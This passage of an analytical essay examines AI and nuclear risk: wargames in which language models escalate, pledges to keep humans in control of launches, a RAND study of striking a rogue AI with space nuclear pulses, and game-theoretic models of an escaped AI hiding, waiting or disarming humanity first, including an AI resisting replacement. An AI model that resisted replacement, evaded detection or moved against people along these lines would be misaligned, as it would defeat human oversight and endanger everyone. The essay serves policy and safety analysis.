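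The rules may have encouraged escalation too. Every game had a winner, and the models faced no real consequences when they "lost a city". No humans played under the same rules, so the study can't show whether people would have been more cautious. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Those models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, which is another reason to distrust any single percentage.

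The games are more useful as a warning against letting language models make or recommend nuclear decisions than as evidence about loss of control. The models were playing assigned roles, and none tried to escape human oversight.

### Pledges to keep humans in charge

Several governments have promised that people will keep control of nuclear launches. In its 2022 National Defense Strategy, the United States said that a human would remain "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as Erin Dumbacher recounts in Foreign Affairs. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* reported in September 2026 that humans still held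 launch authority.

These are political promises, which a later government could drop, and they are hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software a command centre runs. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit.

Supporters of human control often point to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983. His computers showed five American missiles approaching. Procedure required him to pass on the warning, but he judged it false because a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. Orlando also cites a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after its radar detected the moon rising over Norway.

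Human judgement may offer less protection in a crisis, even if the person in charge reasons perfectly. Suppose an alarm is a thousand times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. In calm times, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the alarm should raise it to about 0.1%. In a crisis, when the chance is already 1%, the same alarm should raise it to about 91%.

The pledges are also narrow. The Biden–Xi agreement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the false report about the Chinese ship affected what people believed before they had to make any decision. A president could personally make the final decision after AI had interpreted the radar data, estimated the enemy's intentions and drafted the options. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican in July warned that combining AI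 with nuclear weapons was already eroding human control over such decisions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new kind of fail-safe review that accounts for AI. In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail or cause an unintended launch. A country can do this without a rival's agreement, and the review could cover warning and intelligence systems as well as launch orders.

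During a nuclear crisis, a government might rush an untested model into its cyberdefences. This would threaten human control of AI more directly than using AI in launch decisions, and a promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not prevent it. Governments could reduce the danger by deciding in peacetime which safety tests they will never suspend, even in an emergency, and who may shut down a military AI if its commanders want to keep it running.

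## Using nuclear weapons against an AI

A nuclear crisis between states could weaken people's control of AI even if nobody aimed a weapon at an AI. Some writers worry, more directly, that people might use nuclear weapons, or seem ready to use them, against an AI that has escaped control. The AI would then have a reason to disable people before they could fire.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in October 2025 on the podcast Modern Wisdom. He described three ways a superintelligence might kill everyone: as a side effect of its industry, to use people's atoms for something else, or because people might get in its way by launching nuclear weapons or building a rival superintelligence. The nuclear argument resembles Soares's argument about rivals, except that people already have the weapons. It has four premises:

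1. Nuclear weapons could seriously damage the AI or something it needs.
2. Humans might use them.
3. The AI can foresee this.
4. Disabling humans first is better for the AI than hiding, waiting, persuading or bargaining.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk had concentrated on systems that carry out an assigned objective in an unforeseen way, and had overlooked the possibility that an AGI could come to see people as a threat to its existence.

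### What nuclear weapons could do to an AI

An AI that has copied itself around the world would be much harder to destroy with bombs than one in a single data centre. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do at short notice about an AI that had spread globally and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer leaves out missile strikes on data centres and power stations because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. The nuclear option he examines is detonating warheads in space. Each detonation would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can burn out electronics and damage power grids far below.

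He identifies four things that would have to be true for this to work, and sees a problem with each:

| What would have to be true | Why it might not be |
|---|---|
| The pulse disables the equipment the AI runs on | Ordinary building materials weaken it, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength tenfold. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse. |
| The United States has enough suitable weapons | It would take some 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. |
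| The pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts people's efforts to survive | An AI with shielded robots or backup copies could recover, while people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. |
| Other nuclear powers don't retaliate | Without warning and a believable explanation, the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. |

Vermeer thinks the four conditions may be extremely unlikely to all hold together, especially if the pulses had to cover the whole world. The risk of retaliation alone could cancel the benefit. Suppose officials think humanity has a 30% chance of defeating the AI, and that the pulses would raise it to 40%. If there is a 25% chance that another country responds with a nuclear attack that ends all hope of winning, the overall chance falls back to 30%. This calculation leaves out anyone killed by the loss of electricity.

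If the AI is running in only a few known places, Vermeer suggests cutting off their electricity instead of using nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would therefore be most effective against an AI that people could probably stop without them. His scenario also assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers, so wrecking the human economy would not necessarily disable it.

The other two options he studies are not much more promising. Shutting down the internet might contain an AI but wouldn't destroy it, and a capable system might find other routes. Specialised AI tools could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. He considers these tools somewhat more likely to work, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control. He concludes that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis.

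The first premise is therefore fairly strong for an AI that depends on a few data centres or on the human power grid, but weak for one that has spread widely and can maintain itself.

### Whether humans would fire

Before attacking an AI, a government would have to be sure that an AI had caused whatever alarmed it. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue AI agents found that they needed to correctly identify who or what was behind the cyberattack before they could shape an international response. A foreign government could have launched the same attack, and a nuclear strike on the wrong culprit could start the war that Vermeer fears.

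Governments would also have less drastic options to try first. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends graduated escalation against a hostile AI if people could still regain control, even with extreme losses. If regaining control is impossible, it recommends making society more resilient so that the AI has less to attack. A government that followed this advice would try many other measures before a nuclear strike, which would give a spreading AI time to become harder to hit.

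These obstacles make a nuclear strike unlikely. But as in the argument about rivals, a powerful AI that is wholly indifferent to people might get rid of them to eliminate even a small risk, while one that cares about them slightly could protect itself against them instead.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. A capable AI trained on public writing would probably know about proposals like the one Vermeer examined, but it might misjudge how seriously governments took them. For example, a president might threaten a nuclear strike to frighten an AI, without intending to carry it out, and the AI might believe the threat.

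### Hiding, waiting or striking first

An AI that still depends on people for electricity and chips would lose a great deal in a nuclear war, so it might try to calm a nuclear crisis between states. Yudkowsky similarly expects an AI to avoid giving people any reason to shut it off until it can sustain itself without them, according to Shortform's summary of the interview, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025).

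This restraint would disappear once the AI could run its own factories and power stations. People might get some warning if robots began maintaining power stations or making chips, although companies would also have commercial reasons to automate that work.

Whether an AI gains by waiting to attack depends on how fast it grows stronger and how likely people are to find it first. Suppose it would have a 60% chance of defeating humanity if it attacked today, and a year of steady preparation would raise that to 99%. If people had a 1% chance each month of finding and destroying it, waiting a year would give it an 88% chance of winning. If a harder search raised the monthly chance to 8%, waiting would give it only a 36% chance, so it would do better to attack immediately. Attacking today and waiting a year give it about the same chance of winning when the monthly chance of being found and destroyed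 is 4%.

A determined search could thus provoke an early attack. If the AI was going to attack anyway, that might still be good for people, because an AI that attacks today loses 40% of the time, while one that waits undisturbed loses only 12%. But if the AI would have left people alone, the search would have triggered an avoidable catastrophe.

The AI could also disable the weapons without killing people. It might sabotage missiles or the systems that transmit launch orders, and then prevent governments from building more. This would remove the nuclear threat, though people might find other ways to fight back. As with rival superintelligences, the argument that the AI would kill everyone holds only if it would still find people too hard to control after taking their most dangerous equipment.

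### When both sides prefer peace

Humans and an AI could attack each other even if both would rather live in peace. In this example, each side chooses to strike or wait without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

| | AI waits | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans wait** | 10, 10 | −10, 6 |
| **Humans strike** | 6, −10 | −5, −5 |

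Peace is the best outcome for both sides. But the worst outcome is to be attacked while waiting, so each side does better by striking unless it is at least 56% sure the other will wait. If humans think the AI is only 50% likely to wait, they strike. An AI that foresees this will strike too, even if it had no hostile plans.

Precautions can lower trust on both sides. If governments put their nuclear forces on alert, the AI might copy itself to thousands more computers in case of an attack. The governments might see the copying as preparation for a takeover and raise the alert level further. This is a security dilemma like the one between states, except that neither side has experience interpreting the other's behaviour.

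A more destructive nuclear threat could deter the AI or provoke it. The next table gives only the AI's payoffs, with peace still worth 10.

| Human nuclear threat | AI is struck while waiting | AI strikes while humans wait | Both strike | How sure the AI must be that humans will wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited damage | −10 | 6 | −5 | 56% |
| Severe damage, but a first strike would mostly disarm humans | −40 | 6 | −5 | 90% |
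| Severe damage, and the weapons survive a first strike | −40 | −40 | −40 | Any chance at all |

In the second row, stronger weapons make peace more fragile, because waiting exposes the AI to more damage, most of which it can avoid by attacking. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could likewise make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the third row, the AI gains nothing by striking first, so even a slight chance of peace makes it wait.

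Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines to try to put each other in the position described in the third row. Those submarines might also survive an AI's first strike, but to deter the AI, their missiles would have to be able to hit something it could not replace. Vermeer's findings suggest that a widely dispersed AI might have no such target. His study deliberately excluded ways to deter or coerce an AI, so it offers only indirect evidence about deterrence.

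### Why a bargain might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) asks why humans and an AI would fight rather than make a deal. He uses the *bargaining model of war*, in which two sides either divide what they want or fight for it and destroy some of it. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If they fight, the AI can expect to get 24% of the original total and humans 56%. Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44%, and humans the rest, is better for both than war.

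Goldstein finds three reasons why such deals might fail.

Private information could lead to war because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI believes it has a 60% chance of victory and humans believe they have a 70% chance, the AI will insist on at least 48% of what is at stake and humans on at least 56%. These demands add up to more than 100%, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores don't show how an AI would perform in a war, nobody has ever fought a war against an AI, and humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Each side may also bluff.

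He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile, which in effect puts their own chance of victory at 100%. In that case, no deal would be acceptable to both sides if the AI thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning.

Nuclear weapons could help with this problem, because when a war would be more destructive, there are more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. If war would destroy half of everything, even two sides that were each certain of victory could accept an equal split. But the destruction would have to matter to the AI as well as to people.

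**Shifting power.** Perfect information would not prevent a war if the AI was growing stronger, because people could not trust it to keep a bargain once it was stronger. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year but would have an 80% chance in each of the next nine. If humans fight now, they can expect 56% of everything for all ten years, which is worth 5.6 years of full control. If they keep the peace, the AI might give them everything this year, but afterwards it could demand at least 64%. Humans could then expect the equivalent of at most 4.2 years over the whole decade, so they have a reason to attack immediately, and an AI that anticipates this has a reason to attack first.

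The obvious concessions, such as giving people an off switch or giving the AI the right to improve itself, can make matters worse because they change who would win a later war. Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in AI capability are especially dangerous because bargaining works better when power shifts gradually.

**Missing limits.** Human enemies often limit their wars without a written agreement by not crossing an obvious line, such as a border or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, calls these lines *focal points*. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint therefore makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too.

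An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for their own. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other people. The AI might also care little about the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives, in which case one of the clearest limits in human warfare would disappear.

Goldstein's account is about AI with roughly human-level power. He says strategic models like his don't apply to vastly stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. This limits how far his account supports Yudkowsky's argument, which is about superintelligence. The security dilemma is most plausible before an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, while people and the AI can still hurt each other.

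### Legal rights and other routes to peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that existing law makes conflict more likely. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would benefit from replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives the company and the government reason to try harder to shut it down. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse than the strike-or-wait example above because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

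The paper rejects two simple solutions. Threatening to punish an AI for misbehaviour would have little effect, because it already expects people to turn it off. A promise never to turn it off would not be credible, because people could not show that they would keep the promise as the AI became more capable. A right not to be turned off would also benefit the AI only at people's expense.

One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But ordinary contracts could give both sides something to lose. For example, people might provide computing power in exchange for an AI's cure for a deadly cancer. Billions of small exchanges could make peace worth more to each side than winning a war.

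Trade gives an AI more reason to keep the peace the longer it is likely to last. Suppose attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5 more to an AI than leaving it alone, and trade is worth 1 a year. If each year of trade has a 90% chance of being followed by another, trade is worth 10 in total, and the AI keeps the peace. If the AI is growing so quickly that the chance is only 50%, trade is worth 2, and the AI attacks. Trade may therefore protect least during the rapid change that Goldstein thinks is most likely to cause war.

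Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AIs were better at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would still gain by leaving some work to people. This is *comparative advantage*, the reason a surgeon who types quickly might still hire a typist. But an AI that can take what it wants would compare what people produce with the land and electricity they use, and might prefer to have those for itself.

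Property rights could also speed up the shift in power. An AI that earned money legally could buy robots, chips and power stations until it no longer needed people. Governments could limit what AIs may own, but that would reduce what AIs gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein don't consider these rights sufficient on their own. They think rights would also make it possible to impose enforceable duties on AIs, since a court could take away an AI's property or ongoing business.

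The number and character of the AIs also matter. One participant in the forum discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for people would try to take control, but finds the outcome much harder to predict if the AIs are poorly coordinated or only partly misaligned. Contracts are more likely to hold in the second case, because an AI that breaks its word could face opposition from other AIs that want trade to continue.

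Goldstein has further proposals for each cause of war:

- Better tests of military ability, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions, could help both sides agree about who would win.
- A cap on the growth of AI capabilities, including a ban on AI improving AI, could prevent sudden shifts in power.
- A published "price list" could tell an AI in advance what it would lose for each kind of attack, such as a particular data centre for a particular city.
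- AIs could take part in democratic politics, or have a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

A cap addresses the hardest of these problems, but like any other limit on the AI race, it would require each developer or state to trust its rivals to observe it. A list of penalties could deter only an AI that kept something valuable in a known place and had no copy elsewhere.

A separate territory would give an AI something to lose and give both sides a border to respect, but people could not easily inspect what the AI was building there. If the AI kept its most important computers there, people could threaten to destroy them with nuclear weapons, which would give the AI a stronger reason to disarm people first.
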